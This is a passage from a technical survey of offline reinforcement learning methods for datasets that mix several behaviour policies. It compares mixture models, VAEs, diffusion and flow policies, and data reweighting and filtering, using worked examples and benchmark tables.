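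Wang and colleagues also test whether a dataset has several modes by comparing the log-likelihood of the full mixture with that of its heaviest component alone. The mixture fits better in all 18 D4RL environments they examined. This test is too easy to pass. If A and B steered at −0.08 and +0.08, their actions would form a single peak, but a two-component mixture would still beat either component alone by about 0.4 nats. It would be fairer to compare the mixture with a single Gaussian fitted to all the data.

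### Variational autoencoders

A mixture needs a fixed number of components. A conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) instead represents the choice between actions by a code z, usually a short list of numbers. During training, an encoder reads the state and the logged action and outputs a distribution q(z|s,a) over codes. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the action from the state and a code drawn from that distribution. The objective is to maximise

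E[log p(a|s,z)] − βKL(q(z|s,a) || p(z)),

where β is now a constant, not the behaviour policy, and p(z) is a simple prior such as a standard normal distribution. The KL term keeps the codes close to the prior, because at deployment there is no logged action to encode and the model draws z from the prior instead.

In the two-policy example, the decoder could map negative codes to actions near −0.8 and positive codes to actions near +0.8. But because the decoder is continuous, it must also map some codes to the actions in between. If it passes through these actions near z = 0 with slope L, about 0.4/L of the samples fall between −0.5 and +0.5. Keeping this share below 1% requires a slope above about 40.

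### Advantage weights in the latent space

A VAE fitted to the whole log has no reason to favour good actions. Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues, in *LAPO*, combine two ways of making it do so. They multiply each logged action's term in the VAE objective by exp(A(s,a)/λ), the same weight that AWAC uses, so the decoder mostly learns to produce high-advantage actions. They also train a "latent policy", which chooses the code z that leads to the highest critic value after decoding. (Another option is to give the autoencoder the advantage as an input.)

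The algorithm alternates between updating the VAE, the critic and the latent policy. It also limits each latent code to between −z_max and z_max, because the decoder has only learned from codes that are common under the prior and could turn an extreme code into an action unlike any in the log. Removing this limit made performance much worse on the four tasks Chen and colleagues tried.

In a toy task that illustrates the method, an agent has to get around an obstacle. Going right earns 10, going left earns 1, and anything in between earns 0. The log contains fewer moves to the right than to the left. PLAS, an earlier method, has a latent policy but no advantage weights.

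| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| AWAC with a Gaussian | 2.43 |
| AWAC with a mixture | 4.39 |
| PLAS, sampling codes from the prior | 1.03 |
| PLAS, latent policy | 1.00 |
| LAPO, sampling codes from the prior | 4.24 |
| LAPO, latent policy | 10.00 |

Assuming the mixture and LAPO's decoder rarely produce actions in the middle, their returns imply that each goes right a little over a third of the time. With its latent policy, LAPO goes right every time. PLAS also has a latent policy, but no method can select actions that the model doesn't represent, and PLAS's decoder hardly ever produces the good actions, which are on the right.

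Chen and colleagues also ran experiments on 12 larger tasks with mixed data. The walking tasks combine data from a robot walking forwards, walking backwards and jumping, with rewards recalculated for one of these three behaviours. In the kitchen tasks, a robot arm must complete several jobs in turn. The table gives the average score for each group of three tasks.

| Tasks | AWAC, Gaussian | AWAC, mixture | PLAS | LAPO |
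|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, mixed tasks | 38.3 | 59.1 | −1.4 | 72.2 |
| Maze2D | 56.6 | 25.0 | 43.7 | 154.1 |
| Antmaze | 24.1 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 79.6 |
| Kitchen | 1.4 | 1.8 | 31.7 | 56.4 |

LAPO did best in every group, although each task had only three training runs. Replacing AWAC's Gaussian with a mixture improved results on the walking tasks but worsened them in both kinds of maze, so a more expressive actor does not guarantee better results. The latent policy made a large difference on Maze2D and antmaze, where good trajectories are scarce, but little difference on two Walker2d datasets with plenty of relevant data.

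### How much information must the code carry?

A VAE can represent separate clusters only if its code records which cluster an action came from. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much information this takes. The paper concerns imitation without rewards, but its argument applies to any behaviour model of this type.

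Suppose the logged actions at a state fall into K separate, equally common clusters, and the decoder always reconstructs an action in the correct one. The code then has to distinguish K equally likely possibilities, so

I(A; Z | S) ≥ log K,

where the left-hand side is the mutual information between the action and the code, given the state. For K = 4 this is log 4, about 1.39 nats, or two bits. If the decoder may choose the wrong cluster with probability ρ, the requirement falls to

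log K − H(ρ) − ρ log(K − 1),

where H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ). With four clusters and a 10% error rate, that is 1.39 − 0.33 − 0.11 = 0.95 nats. At an error rate of 75%, which is what guessing would achieve, it is zero.

The KL term in the VAE's objective works against this requirement. Averaged over the data, it equals the mutual information plus a term for the mismatch between the codes' overall distribution and the prior, so the code can't carry information without incurring a penalty. A model that ignores its code has no KL penalty and some reconstruction loss C. The best model must have a total loss no higher than C, so if its own reconstruction loss can't be negative,

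I(A; Z | S) ≤ C/β.

A large enough β therefore makes the clusters indistinguishable. Datres and colleagues tested this on a simulated navigation task with four equally common routes, where the policy takes one image and outputs the whole path.

| β | Information about the route (nats) | Wrong route in reconstruction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.386 | 0% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 1.268 | 4% | 94% |
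| 0.02 | 0.856 | 22% | 73% |
| 0.04 | 0 | 75% | 0% |

C was 0.347 in this task, so an error rate of 10% or less is impossible above β = 0.347/0.95, or about 0.37. In practice the information had already disappeared at β = 0.04. The bound rules out large values of β but doesn't show that smaller ones will work. The right value also depends on the scale of the reconstruction loss, so these thresholds don't carry over to other tasks.

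When the latent code carries no information about the action, the decoder outputs the same action for every code. With squared error, that action is the average of the clusters, so the VAE fails in the same way as a single Gaussian. LAPO's latent policy would then be unable to change the action by choosing a different code.

When β is very small, however, the codes seen in training may no longer resemble those drawn from the prior. This may be why success was slightly higher at β = 0.01 than at 0.001, although the smaller value preserved more information. Datres and colleagues also tried penalties that compare only the overall distribution of codes with the prior, which need not remove information about the clusters. Averaged over four navigation tasks, one such model produced valid paths 72% of the time from encoded actions but only 57% from the prior.

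Advantage weights can reduce the information the latent variable must carry. Perfect reconstruction of two equally common clusters requires log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the weights give the better cluster 90% of the influence on training, it requires 0.33 nats.

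## Do diffusion and flow models solve it?

Like a VAE's decoder, diffusion and flow models turn random noise into actions, but they usually take several small steps instead of one. They don't need a fixed number of components or a compressed code, and in principle they can match almost any distribution of actions.

### How noise becomes an action

A diffusion policy learns to remove noise from actions. Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2024), in *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard training procedure:

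1. Take a logged state s and action a, and pick a random noise level k between 1 and K.
2. Draw Gaussian noise ε and mix it with the action: aₖ = √cₖ a + √(1 − cₖ) ε. The constant cₖ falls towards zero as k rises, so a_K is almost pure noise.
3. Train a network ε̂(aₖ, s, k) to predict the noise by minimising ‖ε − ε̂‖².

To act, the policy starts from pure noise and works back from k = K to k = 1:

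aₖ₋₁ = [aₖ − (1 − qₖ) ε̂(aₖ, s, k) / √(1 − cₖ)] / √qₖ + √(1 − qₖ) ε′.

Here qₖ = cₖ/cₖ₋₁, and ε′ is a little fresh noise, which the last step leaves out.

A flow policy moves noise towards actions along straight training paths. Koirala and Fleming (2025), in *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning*, give the usual version. Training draws noise z, a logged action a and a number t between 0 and 1, and forms the point

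aₜ = (1 − t)z + ta.

A network v(aₜ, s, t) then learns to predict the velocity a − z, again by squared error. To act, the policy draws z and follows the predicted velocity from t = 0 to t = 1. With ten steps, each one adds 0.1 × v to the current point. (t measures progress in generating one action, not time in the environment.)

### Why squared error does not produce the mean

Squared error still produces an average. Liang, Liu and Zhang (2026) state in *Moment Matching Q-Learning* that the best velocity at a point is the mean velocity of all the training paths that pass through it. But this average covers only the actions that could have led to that noisy point, and that set narrows as the noise falls.

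In the two-policy example, where A steers near −0.8 and B near +0.8, a noisy point at t = 0 carries no information about the action, so the best velocity there points toward the overall mean, 0. A point at 0.2 has a 50% chance of being paired with one of B's actions at t = 0, 65% at t = 0.5 and almost 100% at t = 0.9. By the end, the model averages over actions from only one cluster.

The policy therefore needs several steps. If the network has learned the exact velocity and the policy takes equal steps, we can calculate where samples end up.

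| Steps | Samples between −0.5 and +0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.9% |

A single step adds −z to z, so every sample lands exactly in the middle of the gap. About 0.13% of the logged actions fall in that range.

### A smooth map leaves samples in the gap

Paths can't cross in a one-dimensional flow, so the exact flow preserves the order of the noise samples. It sends negative noise to A's cluster and positive noise to B's. The slope of this map at z = 0 is the noise density divided by the action density, which is e³²/10, or about 8 trillion.

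No network needs to be that steep, because a slope of about 300 across the gap would leave only as many samples between −0.5 and +0.5 as the log contains. With a slope of 10, about 4% fall there. Taking several steps helps because their slopes multiply. Five steps that each stretch distances by a factor of 3.1 give a total slope of almost 300, but a network that produces the action in one pass has to be that steep by itself.

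Datres and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If a map from Gaussian noise to actions never stretches distances by more than a factor L, then

L × (share of samples outside the clusters) ≥ (N − 1) × (Δ/2) × φ(Φ⁻¹(q)).

N is the number of clusters that each receive more than a fraction q of the samples, and Δ is the smallest distance between clusters. φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. The theorem holds because noise values leading to different clusters must be at least Δ/L apart, and Gaussian noise always puts some probability in the space between them. In the two-policy example, with Δ = 1, q = 0.4 and L = 10, the theorem guarantees that at least 1.9% of the samples miss both clusters.

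They also measured this trade-off in flow policies on four simulated navigation tasks. The table gives the estimated stretch relative to the distance between routes, and how much of the noise space between routes led to invalid paths.

| Task | Valid routes | Relative stretch | Invalid region between routes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | negligible | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | negligible | 99% |
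| Radial | 16 | 2.6 | 46% | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.7 | 55% | 41% |

The smoother maps had wider invalid regions and failed more often, although the policies still produced at least 15 of the 16 routes. The tasks with 16 routes may be harder for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness.

### Adding the critic to the training loss

A model that only copies the log can't improve on it, so offline methods also have to use the critic. Diffusion-QL (2022) resembles TD3+BC, with a diffusion loss in place of the squared-error cloning term. As Ada and colleagues describe it, the actor minimises

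‖ε − ε̂(aₖ, s, k)‖² − η E[Q(s, a₀)] / E|Q|,

where a₀ is an action that the policy has fully denoised and η is the weight on the critic. The critic's target is r + γ min[Q₁(s', a'), Q₂(s', a')], with a' also from the diffusion policy. Using the lower of two critics' estimates reduces overestimation.

The cloning term no longer pulls the actor towards the gap. But η is the same in every state, so the difficulty with corridors and rooms remains. The diffusion loss also rewards the actor for reproducing each cluster in its logged proportion, as a distribution constraint does. If B's actions are better but rare, the loss discourages the actor from switching completely to B.

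Training is slow because the critic's gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Koirala and Fleming compared Diffusion-QL with IDQL and with their own one-step method, SSCQL, using scores averaged over nine D4RL locomotion datasets.

| Method | Steps per action | Training time | Time per action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-QL | 5 | about 8 hours | 1.27 ms | 87.9 |
| IDQL | 5 | about 1 hour | 2.01 ms | 82.1 |
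| SSCQL | 1 | about 16 minutes | 0.27 ms | 87.9 |

The training times are for different numbers of updates and different batch sizes. IQL with its Gaussian actor scored 77.0. In the results Liang and colleagues collected, a diffusion policy trained only to clone the same datasets averaged 76.3, almost 12 points below Diffusion-QL. Their flow-like method averaged 95.5. Its training time rose from about 18 seconds per thousand updates with one sampling step to about 72 seconds with 16, but two steps were enough for good performance.

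### Choosing among many samples

SfBC (2022), short for "selecting from behaviour candidates", trains a generative model only to imitate the actions in the dataset, without using the critic. To act, the policy draws N actions from this model and uses the critic to choose among them, much as EMaQ does.

IDQL is similar, with a diffusion model and a critic trained by IQL. It doesn't backpropagate through the denoising steps, which helps explain why it trained much faster than Diffusion-QL in the comparison above. The computation moves to run time, because the policy has to generate and score many candidate actions for each decision.

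Sampling rare good actions requires a large N. If B supplies 1% of the actions, 32 candidates include at least one of B's only 28% of the time, and it takes about 300 candidates to reach 95%. A larger N also brings in more of the model's mistakes. If 4% of its samples fall in the gap, 32 candidates include at least one of these 73% of the time, and the policy will choose it if the critic overestimates its value enough.

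### Distilling the flow into one step

Flow Q-learning (2025) avoids both costs with two networks. A flow policy only clones the log. A separate actor turns noise into an action in one pass and maximises

E[Q(s, μ(s,z))] − α E‖μ(s,z) − μ_flow(s,z)‖²,

where μ is the one-step actor and μ_flow(s,z) is the action that the flow reaches from the same noise z. Training an actor to copy a slower model in this way is called distillation.

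The penalty is a squared error, but it doesn't average the clusters, because the flow gives only one action for each z. In the two-policy example, the actor learns to map negative noise to A's actions and positive noise to B's.

SSCQL has no separate flow. Its network learns to predict the logged action a directly from any point aₜ, again with squared error. At t = 0, where the policy starts when it acts, the noise carries no information about a, so the best prediction is the mean of all the logged actions. Without the critic's term, a perfectly trained network would always steer straight ahead in the two-policy example. In practice the network may not reach this optimum, and the critic can move its actions away from the mean. Koirala and Fleming acknowledge that one-step models may be less able to represent many modes. Since SSCQL still matched Diffusion-QL on locomotion, its score is no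 evidence that those tasks require several modes.

Another weakness of the penalty in Flow Q-learning is that it can let training move the actor's actions into the gap between clusters, even when the flow keeps the clusters apart. The penalty grows with the square of the distance from the flow's action, so it is 2.56α for moving an action from A's cluster to B's but only 0.64α for moving it halfway. Suppose the critic's estimate rises in a straight line from 0 at A's cluster to 1 at B's. Then, for any α between about 0.24 and 1.04, the actor's best output for noise that the flow sends to −0.8 lies in the gap, between −0.5 and +0.5.

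Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in general terms in *ReFORM*. Flow Q-learning's penalty controls the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They prove that however small this distance is, the actor can still take actions outside the data. Flow Q-learning took such actions in their two-dimensional toy example.

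They also found that the best weight α depends on the data. On OGBench, a newer benchmark of locomotion and manipulation tasks, a weight tuned on expert data worked well on those data, but a tenth of that weight did better on noisy, poor data. On D4RL locomotion, Koirala and Fleming report an average of only 66.8 for Flow Q-learning, with its lowest scores on medium-replay data.

### Steering the noise

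ReFORM removes the penalty altogether. Like LAPO, it learns which noise to feed into the cloned model:

1. A flow policy clones the log, starting from noise spread uniformly over a ball of fixed radius instead of Gaussian noise.
2. A second flow turns random noise w into new noise z. If one of its steps would leave the ball, the algorithm removes the outward part of that step.
3. The second flow trains to maximise E[Q(s, μ_flow(s, z))], with the cloned flow held fixed.

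Since z never leaves the ball, the policy can only take actions that the cloned flow can produce. This support constraint has no weight to tune, and it doesn't limit how often the policy takes each action. If B supplies 1% of the log, for example, the second flow can send all the noise to B's actions without penalty.

However, this support is that of the fitted flow, not the log. In the two-policy example, the noise fills an interval and the flow is continuous, so if it produces actions at both −0.8 and +0.8, it must also produce every action in between. In higher dimensions, a continuous map still can't send a ball to two separate clusters without some path between them. ReFORM's theorem therefore doesn't rule out actions in the gap. They may be very rare when the cloned flow receives random noise, but the second flow can learn to select the noise that produces them if the critic overrates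 them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy inherits any out-of-distribution errors of the cloned model.

The ReFORM paper tests its method on 40 OGBench tasks with one set of hyperparameters. ReFORM had the best overall distribution of scores on both expert and noisy data, although a version of Flow Q-learning with a weaker penalty roughly matched it over a small range of high scores on the noisy data. The paper uses only three runs per task. It also scales each task's scores between the worst and best methods on that task, so the results show how the methods rank but not how good their policies were.

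In ReFORM's toy example, actions in two opposite corners of the action space have high values. ReFORM reached both corners, while an earlier method that steers the noise with a squashed Gaussian reached only one. Bounded noise was also essential, as ReFORM learned nothing useful in the ablation that used Gaussian noise throughout. Its main drawbacks are that acting requires several steps of the second flow and that training must backpropagate the critic's gradient through those steps. It also learns more slowly than penalty-based methods when the data come from an expert.

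### Going beyond the logged actions

The better action may be very rare in the log or absent from it. ISEP, the method that Chen and colleagues illustrated with two islands of high reward, tries to extend the policy towards such actions. It starts from IQL but trains the value network on two kinds of action:

(1 − p) × expectile loss on logged actions + p × E[(Q(s, â) − V(s))²].

Here â is an action from the current policy. If the policy produces actions with high critic values, V rises, even when those actions are rare in the log.

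The policy then has to learn from both logged actions and its own proposals. Blending the two could produce an action in the gap between them, so each ISEP update trains on the policy's proposals with probability p and on logged actions otherwise.

This random choice is not enough by itself. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues show that its expected gradient is the same as that of a weighted sum of the two losses. A Gaussian actor's mean can therefore still end up between the clusters. The version that can keep both is ISEP-FM, which uses a flow model. During training, this model receives a label for actions with a non-negative advantage, and it sometimes sees actions with no label. At run time it combines the two velocities it has learned:

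v = (1 − w) v(without label) + w v(with "good" label).

A larger w moves the policy further towards good actions. In the island example, 90% of the data lie on the worse island. The flow stayed there at p = 0 and moved to the better island at p = 0.5.

Going beyond the data also means relying on the critic where there is no data. In another toy task, the policy reached a danger zone at p = 1. On D4RL, training diverged at p = 0.9 and above. Chen and colleagues prove that V won't exceed the optimal value if p is small enough, but this offers little reassurance at the values that worked in their experiments, which were between 0.2 and 0.5. With a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem allows p = 0.5 only if the value learned from logged actions is at least 100 below the optimum, and 100 is the highest possible return.

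ISEP-FM averaged 91.5 on D4RL locomotion and 74.8 on the kitchen tasks, compared with 84.0 and 58.6 for the Gaussian version, but it took four to five hours to train instead of about two. About 60% of the locomotion gain came from the three medium datasets, each collected by a single policy, so that gain probably isn't mainly due to modelling several policies' actions.

### When a diffusion policy keeps only one mode

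A model that can represent two modes may not preserve both in training. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a clear failure on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. The block starts 180° from its target, so pushing it clockwise or counterclockwise works equally well. Every training batch paired each demonstration with its mirror image, so the two directions were exactly balanced.

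Ten diffusion policies trained from different random seeds each ran 50 times. On average, a policy went in its more common direction in 97.6% of its runs, and eight of the ten never went the other way. The more common direction varied from seed to seed, so the task itself did not favour either one.

The diffusion process does not cause this failure. Zhang and colleagues calculated the ideal denoiser directly from the demonstrations, and with the same sampling procedure as the trained networks, it produced both directions about equally often. From 256 noise samples, its outputs matched 174 different demonstrated action sequences, compared with an average of 2.6 for the trained networks.

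Their explanation is that, at high noise, the two directions share one averaged prediction, and the network has to learn to separate them as the noise falls. They shifted the noisy input from one direction towards the other and measured how far the predicted action moved. At the noise level where the directions begin to separate, the ideal denoiser's prediction moved by 4.29, but the trained networks' predictions moved by only 0.24. When the response is this weak, a small bias from training can send nearly every sample in the same direction.

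Their remedy is to pair noise samples with action sequences within each training batch so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. In the two-policy example, this would mostly pair negative noise with A's actions and positive noise with B's, so the noise would indicate the cluster from the start. The map would still have to change sharply around zero.

| Task | Less common direction or arm, before | After | Performance before | After |
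|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Stack blocks | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Place bread | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100.0 | 97.8 |

Restoring the lost mode made almost no difference to performance, measured as the percentage of the target covered for Push-T and the success rate for the other two tasks. On two tasks with four modes, success fell from 100% to 93% and from 87% to 73%, partly because the policy still performed poorly in the modes it had recovered.

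In these tests, the collapse reduced diversity but not reward. This failure differs from the Gaussian's because the policy settles on one valid cluster instead of the space between two. Datres and colleagues saw the same difference in a real robot task with two ways of grasping tissue. A policy trained by plain regression averaged the two grasps and never succeeded, while a latent-variable model that had collapsed to one grasp still succeeded 85% of the time.

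Collapse could reduce reward if an obstacle blocked the preferred direction. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason to keep both directions, but they did not test it. Collapse could also matter when one mode is better than the other. Their policies imitate demonstrations without rewards, so which mode survives depends on chance, not its value. If a behaviour model for offline reinforcement learning lost the better mode, choosing among its samples or steering its noise could not reliably recover it.

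## Does it help to separate the data by quality or by source?

Selecting the better policy's data may help more than a richer behaviour model when one policy is much better than the other. In the two-policy example, if policy A drives poorly and policy B drives expertly, the learner needs only B's actions, which form a single cluster that a single Gaussian fits well. If steering left and steering right are equally good, the log contains two useful strategies, and the learner only has to avoid averaging them.

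### Cloning only the best trajectories

The simplest form of selection is to rank the trajectories by return, keep the top 10% and clone them. Singh and colleagues list this method's scores next to those of ordinary cloning and two algorithms that use a critic.

| Dataset | Cloning everything | Cloning the top 10% | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 55.2 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 86.7 |
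| Hopper medium-expert | 52.5 | 110.9 | 105.4 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 107.5 | 109.0 | 108.8 | 109.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 36.6 | 40.6 | 45.5 | 44.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 18.1 | 75.9 | 95.0 | 94.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 26.0 | 62.5 | 77.2 | 73.9 |

Over the six datasets, cloning only the top 10% of trajectories raises cloning's total score from 295.9 to 491.8, closing 96% of the gap to IQL's 500.6. Half the steps in medium-expert data come from an expert, so the top 10% of trajectories are probably almost all the expert's, and cloning them works about as well as using a critic. On medium-replay data, CQL and IQL did better on all three robots. Even the best trajectories there come from a policy that was still learning, so cloning has less good behaviour to copy.

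### Giving good trajectories more weight

A cutoff at 10% is arbitrary. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, keep every trajectory but sample the better ones more often. They start from the fact that most offline algorithms hold the actor close to the behaviour policy. If trajectory i has weight wᵢ and came from policy πᵢ, the combined behaviour policy has the return

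J(β) = Σᵢ wᵢ J(πᵢ).

Uniform sampling gives every trajectory the same weight, so the constraint keeps the actor close to a policy whose return is the average in the dataset. If 95 trajectories return 0 and five return 100, that average is 5.

To raise that return without new data, Hong and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ − α Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ,

where Gᵢ is the trajectory's return, rescaled so that the worst in the log is 0 and the best is 1. Without the second term, all the weight would go to the single best trajectory. The solution is wᵢ ∝ exp(Gᵢ/α), the same exponential form as in AWR, but applied to whole trajectories and to the critic's training as well as the actor's. They use α = 0.1 with IQL and TD3+BC and α = 0.2 with CQL. In the example with five good trajectories out of 100, the good ones receive 99.9% of the weight at α = 0.1 and 89% at α = 0.2.

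A second version uses linear regression to predict the return from a trajectory's starting state. It subtracts this prediction from the trajectory's actual return, so that an easy start isn't mistaken for good behaviour. The two versions performed about equally well on the locomotion tasks, where all episodes start in similar states.

Hong and colleagues also propose a measure of how much a log could gain from reweighting, the "positive-sided variance" of its returns:

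E[max(G − average G, 0)²].

"Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting" uses the positive-sided variance of returns, which is the average squared amount by which trajectories' returns exceed the dataset mean, counting those below the mean as zero. If a share p of the trajectories come from an expert and return 1, and the rest return 0, this variance is p(1 − p)². It is zero when all the trajectories come from one of the two policies and highest when a third come from the expert. In the paper's tests, among datasets with similar average returns, the gain from reweighting grew with this variance.

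Those tests used random data mixed with 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of expert or medium data. The table gives some of the behaviour cloning results, on a scale where the expert scores 100.

| Dataset | Uniform sampling | Top 10% only | Weighted by return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 10% expert | 2 | 77 | 76 |
| Hopper, 1% expert | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Hopper, 10% expert | 5 | 6 | 105 |
| Hopper, 50% expert | 4 | 86 | 110 |
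| Walker2d, 10% expert | 3 | 1 | 106 |
| Walker2d, 50% expert | 1 | 25 | 108 |

Cloning a log that is half expert data gives a score of only 4 on Hopper, probably because most of the log's trajectories come from a robot acting at random. Such a robot soon falls over, so its trajectories are short and it takes many of them to fill half the log. The positive-sided variance that Hong and colleagues report for this dataset implies that only about 2% of the trajectories come from the expert. Every trajectory begins near the same position, so about 98% of the logged actions there are random, and the clone falls before it reaches the states where the expert's data dominate.

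The same calculation explains why the 10% cutoff works on HalfCheetah but fails on Hopper. HalfCheetah episodes don't end when the robot falls, so with 10% expert data, roughly one trajectory in ten is the expert's, and the cutoff selects almost exactly those. On Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, only about one trajectory in 400 is the expert's, so nearly all of the top 10% are still random.

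CQL, IQL and TD3+BC also gained from reweighting. Hong and colleagues report that with reweighting, these algorithms reached expert level on average when only 5% to 10% of the data was good. On 30 ordinary D4RL datasets, however, the algorithms did about as well with uniform sampling as with reweighting. Those datasets contain many more good trajectories, so reweighting has less to correct.

### Dropping the worse episodes

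In their 2025 paper on sample filtering, Chen and colleagues return to a hard cutoff. They score each episode by its average reward per step, or by an average of discounted rewards, and train only on episodes above the mean score. If random, medium and expert policies contributed equal numbers of episodes, with scores of 0, ⅓ and 1, the mean would be 0.44 and only the expert's episodes would remain.

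They tested the filter on a mixture of those three kinds of data. The table gives average returns, which are not normalised.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, all data | 4,591 | 7,473 | 2,217 | 4,164 |
| IQL, filtered by average reward | 4,695 | 10,155 | 2,101 | 4,278 |
| IQL, filtered by discounted reward | 4,480 | 10,540 | 2,297 | 4,705 |
| TD3+BC, all data | 1,767 | 8,769 | 2,649 | 401 |
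| TD3+BC, filtered by average reward | 1,616 | 10,566 | 2,937 | 1,355 |
| TD3+BC, filtered by discounted reward | 1,244 | 10,874 | 2,767 | 3,934 |

BEAR gained the most from filtering, with its return on HalfCheetah rising from 657 to 7,845 under the discounted criterion. On Ant, a four-legged robot, discarding data this way lowered the return in five of the six combinations of algorithm and criterion.

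The scoring rules can also fail to penalise early falls. Average reward per step doesn't distinguish a robot that walks well for 1,000 steps from one that walks equally well for 100 and then falls. The discounted rule, as printed, discounts every reward from the start of the episode and then divides by the episode's length, so at γ = 0.99 the robot that fell would score about 6.3 times as high. The code may discount from each step instead, which would favour the longer episode.

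### Labelling actions by their advantage

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A2PO*, object that weighting throws away the diversity of the data. Their method keeps every action at full weight but tells the model how good each one was. It has three parts:

1. The critic gives each logged action a label, ξ = tanh(Q(s,a) − V(s)), which lies between −1 and 1.
2. A conditional VAE learns to generate actions from the state and the label together.
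3. The actor also takes the state and a label, and chooses the latent code that the VAE's decoder turns into an action.

The actor maximises

w × Q(s, a*) / average |Q| − (a_ξ − a)²,

where a* is its action when the label is 1 and a_ξ is its action when the label is that of the logged action a. This is TD3+BC with one change. A poor action still affects training, but it teaches the actor what to do when the label is low. At deployment the label is always 1.

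If A's actions in the two-policy example have an advantage of −1 and B's have +1, the labels are −0.76 and +0.76, and the two clusters no longer conflict. If both policies' actions are equally good, every label is 0 and the squared error again pulls the actor to the middle of the two clusters. These labels therefore separate good behaviour from bad but can't separate two equally good strategies.

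The labels also depend on the scale of the rewards. If the advantages were ±0.1, the labels would be about ±0.1, and a requested label of 1 would be far from any in the training data.

Qing and colleagues tested A2PO on D4RL's mixed datasets and on nine new datasets that mix random data with medium data, expert data or both. The averages below are calculated from their scores. "Reweighted CQL" is CQL with Hong and colleagues' advantage-based sampling, and LAPO is the advantage-weighted VAE described earlier.

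| Method | D4RL medium-replay and medium-expert | Mixtures with random data |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 81.0 | 37.0 |
| IQL | 83.4 | 54.6 |
| LAPO | 78.1 | 42.2 |
| Diffusion-QL | 93.8 | 56.8 |
| Reweighted CQL | 86.2 | 73.0 |
| A2PO | 91.7 | 89.0 |

Diffusion-QL loses 37 points when the dataset includes random data, although it has the most flexible policy in the table and the best average on D4RL's own mixtures. The two methods that lose least both separate good data from bad. But LAPO also weights actions by advantage and loses 36 points, so advantage weights do not guarantee robustness. The comparison may favour A2PO somewhat if the other methods needed different settings for the new mixtures.

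An ablation suggests that the labels themselves help. When Qing and colleagues gave every logged action the label 1, performance fell considerably, especially on the new mixtures. After normal training, conditioning the actor on labels of −1, 0 and 1 produced policies with clearly different returns.

### Dividing the actions into regions

Osa, Hayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Deterministic Policies*, separate the data without rating its quality. Their algorithm learns a discrete latent variable that divides the state-action space into regions, and trains one deterministic sub-policy for each region. In the two-policy example, one sub-policy could learn to steer at −0.8 and another at +0.8, so neither would learn the average of the two values.

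This works even when both sides are equally good, where A2PO's labels fail. But a region can contain both good and bad actions, and the learner still needs value estimates to choose between sub-policies, as Learning on One Mode does to choose a component. Osa and colleagues report that the mixture reduced the build-up of critic error during training and improved results on D4RL.

### Good segments of bad runs

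A trajectory with a low return may still contain some of the best behaviour in the log. Suppose two runs pass through the same junction.

| Run | Reward before the junction | Reward after the junction | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy follows run 1 to the junction and run 2 from there, for a return of 11. A critic can find this policy by bootstrapping. With no discounting, it learns that run 2's action at the junction is worth 5 and run 1's is worth 0, so the junction is worth 5 to a policy that takes the better action. The target for run 1's opening action is then 6 + 5 = 11, although no logged run earned that much.

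A filter that keeps only the better run discards the only evidence about how to earn the last 5 points. Hong and colleagues' weights would do nearly the same, because the returns rescale to 1 and 0, and at α = 0.1 run 1 then gets about 22,000 times the weight of run 2. Singh and colleagues argue more generally, using drivers as an example, that a learner should aim to match the best driver in each situation, which would make it better than any one of them.

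*Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, by Anakewat, Osa and Harada (2026), uses a dataset with this structure. In D4RL's kitchen-mixed data, a robot arm performs various jobs, but no trajectory completes the four target jobs in sequence. Their method, QDOS, weights 20-step segments, rather than whole trajectories, by advantage, so a good segment can get a high weight even if the rest of the run was poor. With its better setting, QDOS completed all four jobs in every run, while a similar method without advantage weights averaged 3.4, but both methods also trained in the simulator after learning from the log. Among purely offline methods, IQL, which has a critic, scored 51.0 on this dataset and cloning scored 51.5, so a critic does not ensure that an algorithm joins the segments.

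Hu's sampling method, described earlier, selects data even more finely, by the advantage of each single step. In the example above, it would favour run 1 before the junction and run 2 after it, if the critic's estimates were right.

Bad runs are also useful to the critic. If the log contains a collision, the critic can learn that driving straight at the obstacle is worth −10. Filtering out the runs that crashed leaves a gap in the data where the critic has to extrapolate. Training the critic on all the data and filtering only the actor's would avoid this. Hong and colleagues found that raising a dataset's average return improved performance up to a point, then reduced it. They suspect that the datasets with the highest returns covered too few states and actions.

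### Luck that looks like skill

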